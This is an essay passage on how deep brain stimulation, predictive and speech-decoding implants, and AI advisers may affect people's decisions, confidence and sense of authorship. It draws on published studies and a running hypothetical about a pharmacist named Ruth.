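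In *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2016), Voon, Droux and colleagues tested 12 patients with the disorder on two successive days, with their brain stimulators on one day and off the other. Neither the patients nor the tester knew which setting was in use. In one task, the patients saw two jars, one with 80% red beads and 20% blue, the other with the proportions reversed. Beads from one jar appeared one at a time, and the patients had to decide which jar they came from. Before deciding, they drew an average of 12.6 beads with stimulation off and 10.7 with it on, while healthy volunteers drew 5.5.

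So far this resembles the results in Parkinson's disease. But when the patients chose between a smaller sum of money at once and a larger sum later, stimulation made them less willing to wait. Researchers usually score such choices by assuming that a sum *A* after *D* days feels worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) now, where a higher *k* means steeper discounting. The average *k* was 0.022 with stimulation off and 0.030 with it on. At those rates, £100 in two months feels worth about £43 now without stimulation and £36 with it. For the healthy volunteers, whose average *k* was 0.014, it would feel worth about £54.

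This looks like a change in values, or at least in how much the future counts. A similar change in Ruth might lead her to give more weight to the higher salary, which starts next month, than to the years her mother will need her. But the result is fragile. Voon and colleagues had predicted that stimulation would make people more willing to wait, as damage to the nucleus does in rats. Neither of the differences on the study's two main measures would remain significant after a strict correction for testing both. Greater impatience might also reflect a dislike of uncertainty rather than of waiting, because a promised payment might never arrive. And the patients with electrodes further back had Parkinson's disease, so the contrast might be due to the illness rather than the position of the electrode.

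With those reservations, the site of stimulation seems to matter more than whether the brain is stimulated. A company that said its implant "only affects decision speed" would need to show this for the exact site it stimulates, since evidence from a neighbouring part of the same nucleus might not apply.

The bead task also shows why findings in patients may mislead us about healthy customers. People with OCD may check many times that the stove is off, and the patients in this study gathered more than twice as much evidence as healthy people. Stimulation brought them slightly closer to normal, which was probably good for them. The patients in the study by Pote and colleagues also started out more cautious than healthy volunteers. Ruth's caution is already normal, so reducing it by the same amount would take her away from normal.

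She might not notice, either. With stimulation, the OCD patients saw fewer beads before answering but were just as confident in their answers as without it. Their answers were also about as likely to be right, so the beads they skipped would have added little on this task. But on a task where the missing evidence mattered, a person who still felt just as confident would have no warning that she had seen too little.

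### Personality after the operation

Small changes in decision thresholds or patience could add up to a different character over the years. Case reports and interviews have described patients who felt unlike themselves after deep brain stimulation (DBS), and the idea that DBS can change who someone is has reached the general public. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* by asking patients before DBS what they were most afraid of losing.

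Researchers invited consecutive patients with Parkinson's disease at the Cleveland Clinic, and 52 of the 54 eligible patients joined. Each patient named three personal characteristics. Many chose traits connected with positive emotion, such as humour or friendliness, and others chose mental abilities, kindness or integrity. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, then rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery and again 6 and 12 months after it. Forty-nine pairs completed all three rounds.

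On average, the ratings rose. Merner and colleagues counted a change as meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread in scores. At six months, 23 patients reported a meaningful gain in at least one characteristic, 4 reported a meaningful loss, and the other 22 reported neither. Care partners reported meaningful gains for 21 patients and losses for 4.

This is encouraging for the continuity position and counts against the idea that implants commonly take away what people value most in themselves. The average scores moved towards the patients' recollections of themselves before the illness, so much of the gain may have been the recovery of lost traits, which healthy people don't have to recover. The study had no comparison group of patients who went without surgery, so lower drug doses or relief at having had the operation might account for part of the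 change. It would also have missed some of the changes that matter here. If a patient feared losing her sense of humour but kept it and became more impatient with money, her three ratings would not show the change.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reached a much gloomier result in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*. They asked 17 patients with DBS, 15 patients with a pump that delivers a dopamine drug into the intestine, and a close relative of each to recall how the patient had changed since treatment began. Of the 17 patients with DBS, 12 reported becoming less outgoing, 11 more anxious or emotionally unstable, and 11 less organised and disciplined. Fourteen of their relatives reported that the patient had become more anxious or unstable.

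Merner and colleagues measured change using ratings recorded before the operation, while Scharfenort and colleagues relied on memory. Half of Scharfenort's patients with DBS had received it at least four years earlier. Parkinson's disease gets worse over such a period, and a tired, worried spouse may remember the early years as better than they were.

The second study's scoring also made change much easier to find. Participants marked each of 44 descriptions as increased, decreased or unchanged, and the researchers added up the marks for each trait. Any total above or below zero counted as a change. If a relative marked one of the eight descriptions of anxiety and instability as increased and the rest as unchanged, the patient would have counted as more anxious or unstable. A change that small would be very unlikely to meet the standard that Merner and colleagues set.

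Selection may also have affected the results. Scharfenort and colleagues first invited 67 patients, but only 24 of them were included in the analysis, along with 8 from another study. Seven of the 17 patients with DBS thought their movement symptoms had worsened since treatment began. People who are disappointed with a treatment may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its effects.

Two thirds of the patients who had pumps and no electrodes also reported becoming less organised and disciplined, and just over half reported more anxiety or instability. The researchers did not assign treatments at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. But if people without brain implants report a similar decline, the illness, the drugs and age become more likely explanations than electrical stimulation.

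The later study shows why a patient's own view may not be enough. Eight of the patients with DBS thought they had become more agreeable, while several relatives thought the opposite. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, note in their review that impulsivity or altered self-esteem after DBS is often more obvious to caregivers than to patients. Relatives can also be wrong, particularly when a patient's recovery has upset the balance of a marriage. If Ruth's implant made her blunter with her mother, Ruth might call it honesty, and it would be hard to tell whether she or her mother was describing the change correctly.

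### Devices that choose the moment

Most DBS runs continuously at a setting a clinician has chosen. Closed-loop stimulation, which responds to recorded brain activity, is closer to the AI implant Ruth might have. Herz and colleagues used it to produce the bursts of stimulation in their 2018 experiment. The device measured beta waves, a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, in the subthalamic nucleus and switched the current on whenever they rose above the patient's median level. The stimulation relieved movement symptoms as well as continuous stimulation did, though the current was on less than half the time.

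Because high beta activity triggered the stimulation, the beta activity itself might have changed the patients' decisions. To check this, Herz and colleagues used the session without stimulation and marked the moments when the device would have switched on. Decisions at those moments showed no comparable effect, which suggests that the stimulation was responsible.

A later experiment described in the 2024 review delivered bursts on a schedule instead of using the brain signal to time them, so about half of all trials received current in any given tenth of a second. Bursts around the time the dots appeared stopped patients from slowing their decisions when told to be accurate. Bursts several hundred milliseconds later instead affected how fast they moved. The first window was earlier than the one in the 2018 experiment, perhaps because patients knew the instructions in advance but had to watch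 a trial to learn how hard it was.

Neither experiment used AI. One device followed a fixed rule about a single brain rhythm, and the other followed a set schedule. An AI implant could learn when current most affects a particular person. In principle, it might use those moments to help her override a first impulse, an ability psychologists call cognitive control. But the bursts in these experiments weakened the pause before a hard choice, and a helpful device would need to strengthen that pause when she was about to act rashly.

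The developer's training target would matter, as it would for an implant that gives advice. If the developer rewarded the implant for reducing the time Ruth spent worrying over decisions, lowering her threshold would be an efficient way to do it.

The burst experiments could detect an effect of current on decisions because some trials received it at a given moment and otherwise similar trials did not. As a safeguard, Ruth's implant could likewise withhold stimulation at random and record when it did, so that someone could later compare her decisions with and without it. Because she checks prescriptions by the hundred, the comparison might show within weeks whether she was missing more errors with stimulation. It would be of little use for the job offer, which she will decide on only once.

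## What people with predictive and decoding implants report

Deep brain stimulation can speed up a decision without producing anything the patient can notice. An implant that advises its user or completes what she starts produces a noticeable output, such as a warning or a sentence on a screen, but she may come to see that output as her own. People who have used such devices can say whether they came to see it that way and whether they could still tell what the device had contributed. Both may be true, because someone can feel that an implant is part of her and still know exactly what it does.

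### Six people with a seizure warning

A company called NeuroVista made the epilepsy implant that comes closest to an advising version of Ruth's, and began testing it in Australia in about 2010. Surgeons implanted it in 15 people whose drugs had failed to control their seizures. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of them for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017).

Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and leads through the neck carried the signal to a unit below the collarbone. The trial team fitted an algorithm to each patient's recordings to learn which patterns tended to precede that person's seizures. A handheld unit then warned the wearer with light and sound. The wearer decided how to respond, for example by taking a drug or getting somewhere safe. Like Ruth's implant, the device used weak AI.

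Four of the six said the device gave them more confidence or control. Patient 1 felt able to do things like play cricket, but didn't think the device had changed him as a person. Patient 2 did things he or she would not normally have done, and Patient 5 felt more confident in some respects. Patient 6 described a much bigger change. The device seemed alien to her at first, then as familiar as a teddy bear, and eventually she said "it was me, it became me". She slept better, felt less stressed and thought she made better decisions.

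Patient 4 ignored the warnings. Patient 3 said the unit was always beeping and red, which made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do. She became depressed, as she had been earlier in her life.

Only one of the six people described the device as part of herself. Even she could presumably tell its warnings from her own hunches, because they came from a box she could put down. She relied on the predictions and built her life around them, but nothing in her account suggests that she mistook them for her own thoughts.

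Gilbert and colleagues think Patient 3 suffered because the device conflicted with how she saw herself. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist, and the beeping made that impossible. A simpler explanation is also possible. A patient can learn almost nothing about when a seizure will come from a warning that is nearly always on, so it would have reminded her of the danger without helping her plan around it. If so, she was right that she had gained no control.

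They suggest that doctors might reasonably refuse such implants, for now, to people whose illness has already troubled their self-image. In a related study of 17 patients with deep brain stimulation, those who had felt most alienated by their illness before surgery reported the most estrangement from themselves afterward. But a strict version of this rule might have kept the device from Patient 6, who valued it most. She also had a troubled relationship with her epilepsy, calling the illness "an opposition to me" and blaming it for depression and anguish.

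### Better decisions or more confidence

Patient 6 is almost certainly Rita Leggett, the subject of the Star-Telegram's 2023 article *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, because the quotations in the two accounts are nearly identical. Leggett averaged three seizures a month before the trial. When the device warned her, she took clonazepam, a drug that treats seizures, and she had none in two years.

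Luck is very unlikely to explain a change that large, so there is good evidence beyond her own opinion that she could bathe or bake more safely. The evidence that her judgment improved is much weaker. She may have weighed things just as before, with better information about one risk. Better sleep and less worry may have helped her think. Clonazepam also treats panic disorders, so some of her new calm may have come from the tablets.

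She also said that with the device nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues see this as a distorted view of her abilities, and caution that first-person accounts can't establish whether such feelings are accurate. Someone who drives only when the device shows low risk and someone who has simply become bolder might both tell an interviewer that they decide with more confidence.

Acting on a warning also makes it hard to tell whether the warning was right. Suppose the device gives 100 warnings, of which only 40 would have been followed by a seizure, and the wearer takes a drug after every warning, which prevents all 40. She has no seizures, just as she would if every warning had been correct. She might reasonably conclude that the device is never wrong, even though 60 of her doses were unnecessary. Ruth would have the same difficulty if her implant warned her against the new job and she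 stayed where she was.

Interviews are good evidence about what it is like to live with an implant, because only the wearer can report it. But six volunteers' recollections of a trial can't show whether their decisions improved. To learn that, researchers would need to have wearers record their choices and reasons at the time, and then to compare outcomes in periods with and without the warnings.

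### When the company failed

Investors balked at a product that required opening the skull, and NeuroVista ran out of money. The implant's battery lasted only three years, and the company had the devices removed. Leggett tried to buy hers, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to have the device removed. Her seizures came back, and she kept feeling that she had left something behind.

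Gilbert, Ienca and Cook interviewed her over six years and concluded in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) that removing the implant had done her lasting harm. Ienca has compared the removal to taking out an organ without the owner's consent, which he thinks only medical necessity could justify.

Leggett lost both a reliable seizure warning and what she experienced as a part of herself, and the two losses are hard to separate. A wristband that predicted seizures equally well would have restored the warning. If she had still grieved, that would support the comparison with an organ, whereas if the wristband had consoled her, that would suggest she had lost an extremely good tool. Nobody could offer her such a wristband, so we can't tell from her case which comparison fits better.

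Zhao and Lin, who call her Patient R, use her experience to argue that consent given before implantation may not settle whether the device can later be removed. They accept that a participant can validly agree beforehand to the surgery, the research and even the planned end of the trial. Illness and childbirth also change people in ways they can't foresee, so not knowing in advance what life with an implant is like isn't enough to support their conclusion. They combine it with a second premise, that the device has become part of the person's ability to act.

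They want researchers to ask again when the participant has gained reliable control of the device, when it has begun to affect her daily life, near the end of the trial, and whenever she says she wants to keep the device or have it removed. She should be able to leave a study without having the implant removed. If the device has become part of her sense of self, they suggest keeping it should be the default unless it poses a serious health risk that doctors can't manage.

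One objection is that people can bind their future selves, as they do with advance directives for medical care. Zhao and Lin reply that doctors don't normally enforce a directive against a patient who is competent now and has changed her mind. Leggett's supporters also make a legal argument based on "neurorights", proposed human rights that would protect such things as mental integrity and the continuity of a person's mental life. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz thinks existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. Zhao and Lin say their argument works under either approach. This seems correct, because their argument is about whose decision counts rather than what a court should call the injury.

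The practical objections are harder to answer. An implant left in place can cause infection or shift position, and an old one may prevent the patient from receiving a better one. Someone also has to pay for upkeep. A right to refuse removal would have let Leggett keep the electrodes, but the battery would soon have died. She needed somebody with a duty to keep the device running after the company had gone. Zhao and Lin cite a study of 44 researchers and patients that found no clear standard for what should happen to experimental implants when a trial ends. Requiring companies to set aside money for maintenance before they operate on anyone might have helped Leggett more than another consent form.

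An implant that modulates brain activity might itself produce the wish to keep it. Leggett's device only warned her, so she wanted to keep it because of her experience of what it did. If Ruth's stimulator made her calm and contented, she might want to keep it because she felt that way, and asking her again while it was running would not be a neutral test. It might be better to ask her both with the current on and after several weeks with it off, if stopping it was safe.

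### "I moved my arm"

Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had tried BCIs. Eight had managed to operate one, and all eight felt that they were the ones acting, a feeling psychologists call the sense of agency.

Two of the nine had electrodes in their brains and used them to control robotic arms. One, whom the interviewers call Nicole, said the arm became hers on about the second day of training. She stopped talking about moving the robotic arm and began to say "I moved my arm". The other, Neil, said controlling the arm usually just felt like using a tool.

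Some users also blamed themselves when the device went wrong. Walter was annoyed with himself for not concentrating, and Wolfgang felt responsible because the computer could not be making mistakes on purpose. Zhao and Lin take such self-blame as a sign that the technology has become part of the person. But Walter and Wolfgang wore caps with electrodes on the scalp, and each had used the system in only three sessions. The two people with implants were more willing to blame the equipment. Nicole said the technical team usually found a fault in the training, the hardware or the software, while her brain "was doing what it was supposed to do". Self-blame may show little more than a habit of assuming that computers carry out instructions correctly.

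Kögel and colleagues noticed that users said "I" when describing successes but spoke of "a wrong command" when describing failures. They suggest this may reflect an illusion of control, in which people credit themselves with results they didn't entirely cause.

Experiments have produced that illusion deliberately. *Mine Works Better*, a study of BCI control in virtual reality, reviews several in which researchers made the device seem to respond when the participant's brain signals had not triggered it. People could feel agency even when they had no control. In one experiment, participants controlled a robotic avatar that responded correctly 80% of the time, and they rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers added enough faked successes to bring the rate to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6. In another experiment, flattering feedback helped people who were poor at producing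 the right brain signals, but those who were good at it got worse.

These results suggest that people judge whether they caused something largely by whether it matches what they wanted. When they move their own arm, they also feel the movement in their muscles and joints. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) trained people to control a robotic hand by imagining movements. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, they point out that such interfaces lack this bodily feedback. When the result is a poor match for what people wanted, they begin to doubt that they caused it. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, seven people using a headset reported only partial or low control, and one wasn't sure whether the computer had sometimes acted by itself.

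Nicole's remark is therefore good evidence of how it felt to use the arm, but weak evidence of how much of the movement came from her. If a machine controlled more of the movement without her noticing, and the arm still did what she wanted, she might feel more in control than before.

### An AI copilot for the last inch

In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues describe a robotic arm that two people controlled through brain implants. The arm's software used computer vision, inferred what the user was trying to do, and combined the user's commands with its own. The researchers could adjust how much it helped. Tasks felt easier with the help, and users completed some that they previously couldn't.

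Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested a similar idea without surgery. Three people without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down wore caps that recorded brain activity from the scalp. In one task, they steered a cursor to targets on a screen. With an AI copilot, the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate, according to the abstract reproduced by Special Education Today. In another task, participants used a robotic arm to pick up a block and put it on a marked cross.

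| Participant | Attempts in each condition | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Unimpaired, first | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Unimpaired, second | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Unimpaired, third | 32 | 12 | 30 |

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that, with help, the paralysed man could also move four blocks in a set order in about six and a half minutes. The figures make the technology look somewhat better than it is, because Lee and colleagues continued only with people whose brain signals they could decode. They stopped testing two other people with paraplegia after one day.

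The division of labour in the arm task was fairly clear. The participant chose a block and steered the arm, while a camera located the blocks and crosses. Once the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, it picked the block up automatically, and it set blocks down in the same way. Neighbouring blocks were at least 12 centimetres apart, so the copilot could not pull the arm from one block to another.

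That is a good way to leave the choice to the person, but it works only if the blocks are far enough apart. If they had been two centimetres apart, the rule for grabbing them would have determined which one the arm took. An earlier version of the software also used the direction the user was steering. In one trial with the paralysed man, that version took a wrong block instead of the correct next one. An onlooker would probably have thought that he had chosen badly.

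Mistakes were easy to identify in these tasks because the experimenters had said which block should go where. Nobody has specified which of Ruth's two jobs is the right one, and on her own scale they are only 2 points apart. If her implant completed the decision once she seemed to be leaning one way, a passing mood could be enough to trigger it. The result would roughly match what she wanted at that moment, and people feel that an action was theirs when there is such a match.

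In the experiments on shared control and stopping, people also found it harder to interrupt an action they shared with a machine. An implant that completes a decision would therefore need to pause before any step Ruth could not undo.

### Who wrote the sentence?

A man known as T15, who is paralysed by ALS and whose speech is barely intelligible, has used a speech implant at home. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that in nearly two years he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. Before the implant, people trained to understand him could relay about 7 words a minute.

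As T15 tries to speak, 256 electrodes record activity in the part of his brain that controls speech. A neural network estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and language models turn these estimates into the likeliest sequence of words. In simplified form, the software looks for the sentence with the highest value of

P(signal given sentence) × P(sentence)

where the first term is how well the brain signal fits the sentence, and the second is how common such a sentence is in ordinary language.

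The second term corrects many errors, but it also favours what people usually say. Suppose Ruth had such an implant and tried to tell the hospital "I can't start in May". The signal might fit "can't" only twice as well as "can", because the words sound similar. If "I can start in May" were five times as common as her sentence in the language model's training text, the decoder would favour "can" by 2.5 to 1, and the screen would show the opposite of what she meant. Better electrodes would reduce the language model's influence by giving a clearer signal. If the signal fitted "can't" ten times as well as "can", the decoder would favour "can't" by 2 to 1.

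T15 could see each sentence and rate it. Card and colleagues asked him to be strict, so that "cat" for "cats" counted as an error. He rated 53.3% of the sentences as completely correct. He corrected another 12.9%, changing about one word in eight. He rated 26.1% as mostly correct and left them unchanged. The language models can make mistakes sound quite natural. One sentence he rated mostly correct was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

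His ratings give some reason to doubt that he sometimes accepted a fluent sentence and came to believe he had meant it, though nobody can check this directly because his private intentions left no other record. In tests where he silently mouthed sentences the researchers had chosen, the software got 96.5% of the words right. If errors fell at random, about 68% of sentences of his average length, just under 11 words, would be perfect. He approved only 53.3% of his own sentences. Older software and harder topics may explain the gap, but if he had approved whatever sounded good, he would be expected to approve more sentences than the tests predict.

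T15 seems clearly to have authored these sentences. He had the words in mind before the software finalized them, and he could reject its output. The people who used to interpret his speech also had to guess at words, and no one would have called them the authors. When he let a small error stand, he was like someone who signs a letter without correcting the typist's mistakes.

His approval has a lasting effect, however, because Card and colleagues used the sentences he marked as correct to train later versions of the decoder. If he occasionally approved a wording he had not intended, the decoder would learn to associate his brain signals with that wording. Listeners would have no way to notice, because the system can read his sentences aloud in a synthetic version of his voice from before his illness.

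It is less clear who the author is when software supplies words the person has not yet formed. The Neuralink demonstration in which a participant silently gives Grok a command is a step in that direction. If Ruth silently told an agent to accept the job politely, and it wrote four sentences, she would be the author of the acceptance but hardly of the wording. That might not matter unless the agent added that she could start immediately. She would then have made a promise she had never considered, in a letter that was otherwise what she wanted.

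Ruth would be in an even weaker position if she had not made up her mind. T15 can catch an error because he knows what he was trying to say. When Ruth's implant finishes "Thank you, I would" with "be delighted to accept", she may have no intended ending to compare it with. She would have to work out what she wanted to say before she could reject the suggestion, but she could accept it with one click.

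## Whether people check AI advice or adopt it

Nobody has measured how often people with implants would accept a suggestion like the ending to Ruth's letter without checking it. But researchers have run many experiments with AI advice on a screen, and several recent ones test whether people check an answer before they adopt it.

The results should apply to an implant that gives advice, but not to one that modulates brain activity, because that kind gives its user no answer to check. Ruth would still have to judge whether the advice looked plausible and whether it was worth checking. The experiments may overstate how careful people would be with an implant, because participants usually knew which answers came from the machine and often had to ask for them. They may also understate it, because most participants had only just started using the system, while Ruth would have years to learn where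 her implant makes mistakes. Most of the experiments also use questions with a known right answer, unlike Ruth's decision about her job offer.

### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe three experiments on "cognitive surrender", their term for deferring to an AI system by adopting its output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one part of a task, such as a sum, and keeps thinking about the rest.

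Each participant tried seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a pen and a notebook cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10p, but most people first think it costs 20p. Some participants could consult ChatGPT in a window beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore its answers.

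In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those with the assistant opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments. The last two columns include puzzles on which the participant never opened the chat.

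| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The assistant did less harm than the 79.8% figure suggests, because its wrong answers were mistakes that people often make by themselves. In the first experiment, a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If it had no effect on the puzzles where people left the chat closed, it must have lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the ones where they opened it. So in about two thirds of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. The assistant failed to correct these mistakes and may have made people surer of them.

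People solved about 51% of the puzzles with an assistant that was wrong about half the time, compared with 46% without it, so adopting its answers wasn't foolish either. On these figures, the assistant would have raised average accuracy as long as more than about 36% of its answers were right. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw told PsyPost that surrender is not inherently bad and that the key issue is whether people can tell when AI is helping them think and when it is thinking for them.

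The results on confidence suggest that people often can't tell when the assistant is wrong. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for those without it, and those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings did not differ significantly between puzzles on which the assistant was right and those on which it was wrong. People were still right more often when they felt surer, but if Ruth checked her implant only when she felt doubtful, she would miss many of its errors.

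The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, accuracy was 46.9% without the time limit and 32.6% with it. Hurried people who used the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Unhurried users solved 80.0% and 20.4%. Relative to the unaided puzzle, correct advice raised accuracy more for hurried people (38.7 points against 33.1) and wrong advice lowered it less (20.5 points against 26.5), presumably because they had fewer right answers to lose. Ruth might therefore gain most from an implant in a busy week, when she would make more mistakes without it.

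In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often. Evidently, people can tell good advice from bad better than they usually do, if they make the effort.

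But payment and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles without AI. When the assistant was wrong, the paid group scored 18.7 points below its own unaided accuracy, and the unpaid group 11.7 points below. These gaps are imprecise because each participant attempted just one puzzle unaided, but they don't suggest that payment and feedback reduced the harm from bad advice. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Ruth's job decision would give her a motive to be careful but no feedback.

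In all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to. Ruth checks prescriptions for a living, but that skill may not help her check AI advice about taking a job in another city, which she has done only once.

Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from people's answers, without observing whether anyone checked. Someone who worked through the pen puzzle and still missed the trick would count as having surrendered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy. It also says that future work should measure checking directly. The researchers chose questions that the AI would nearly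 always get wrong, and people might behave differently with a reliable adviser. Still, the two jobs are only 2 points apart on Ruth's own scale, so "I don't know yet" could be her most accurate answer, and an implant with a ready recommendation might make her less likely to give it.

### How a small bias grows

Even someone who rejects a particular piece of advice may gradually absorb the adviser's way of judging. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, demonstrated this with a task in which people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The experiment then went as follows:

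1. Fifty people judged 100 groups each and called 53% of them more sad, a small bias.
2. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgments. When they tested it on new groups, it called 65% of them more sad.
3. A new set of 50 people first did the task alone and called 49.9% of the groups more sad.
4. These people then judged 300 more groups. Each time, they answered first, saw the network's answer and could change their own.
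5. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, shifted from 50.7% more sad in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's judgments were inconsistent. If the faces gave it no usable information and people said "sad" 53% of the time, it would predict their answers best by saying "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training a network on random labels with a 3-point tilt towards sad, and it called every group sad. A network trained on accurate labels with the same tilt reproduced only the 3-point tilt.

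An implant that learned from Ruth's choices could do the same to her. In the decision model described earlier, she would choose to stay 88% of the time if she faced the job offer repeatedly. An implant built to predict her most likely choice would predict "stay" every time. If it presented that prediction as advice, it would turn her tendency to stay into a fixed rule, and she might come to think of herself as someone who never moves.

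The experiment did not complete the feedback loop, because nobody trained a second network on the final participants' answers. An implant that kept learning from its user would complete it. The bias might or might not keep growing then, since people also have other sources of correction. In the first group, for instance, the bias was largest in the opening block and mostly faded with practice.

When participants saw answers from other people instead of the network, their own first answers didn't drift toward the bias. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements with other people, compared with 33% of disagreements with the network.

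Glickman and Sharot then switched the labels. People who thought the network was a person gave way in 17% of disagreements, while those who thought a person was an AI system gave way in 32%. In both groups, first answers still drifted by about 5 points. Believing that advice comes from AI may therefore make people more compliant, so labels might not protect them as hoped. A label would let Ruth identify the implant's contribution, but it might also make her more likely to defer to it. None of these experiments tested advice that people mistook for their own thoughts.

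A second set of experiments used moving dots. Participants estimated what percentage were moving to the right, and then decided how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate before seeing it. One algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points. After five blocks with it, people had absorbed about a fifth of this bias. Their own estimates were about 5 points too high, even though they always gave them before seeing the algorithm's.

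Other people worked with an accurate algorithm, and their own estimates became more accurate. This is good evidence for the continuity position, because they learned to judge better instead of copying an answer. Go and chess players have had many more years to learn from superhuman programs.

However, people said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, even though both had changed their estimates by the same amount. If Ruth's implant exaggerated the pain of moving, she could sincerely report that it had hardly affected her.

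Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect on a social judgment, as well as on judgments about faces and dots, which matter little to people. White men made up 85% of the pictures of financial managers that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced. After looking at such pictures, participants more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, but they did not do so after looking at abstract patterns. People may still hold on to their values more firmly than to their impressions of a half-second picture.

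### When the assistant is taken away

People can think less hard while they have help without becoming worse at thinking, just as someone who takes the lift can still climb the stairs. Studies of AI assistance often don't distinguish reduced effort from reduced ability.

The best-known example is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. As *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) summarises it, ChatGPT users showed the weakest neural connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays. In a last session, with only 18 participants, people who had been using ChatGPT remained less engaged when they wrote without it. The MIT team called the result "cognitive debt", after "technical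 debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time at first but create more work later.

Most of this is evidence about effort. Weaker connectivity during assisted writing is roughly what one would expect if the software was doing some of the work. Only the last session bears on lasting harm, and it had very few participants. People who had written fewer essays unaided might also have been less engaged because they were out of practice, which a few more essays might fix. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) argues for a more conservative interpretation of the findings. The writers' low sense of ownership is reassuring in one way, since it suggests they had not mistaken the software's work for their own.

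Larger randomised trials give better evidence. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In each, half or slightly more of the participants had an AI assistant that could give them the full answer to every problem. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

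| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before the assistant appeared, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

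Later performance seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who were never given AI. The two groups of users had done about equally well on the screening problems. But they chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less willing to work from the start.

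People who had asked the AI for answers did worse at the end than they had on the easy problems at the beginning, while those who had never had AI did about as well as before. A drop in effort explains this better than a loss of ability, since it seems unlikely that anyone forgot how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. Skipping problems can account for at most about half of the gaps in the table, so people must also have made poorer attempts at the problems they did try, perhaps because they were less careful or had practised less. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels slower and harder after instant answers. They tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect would last until the next day.

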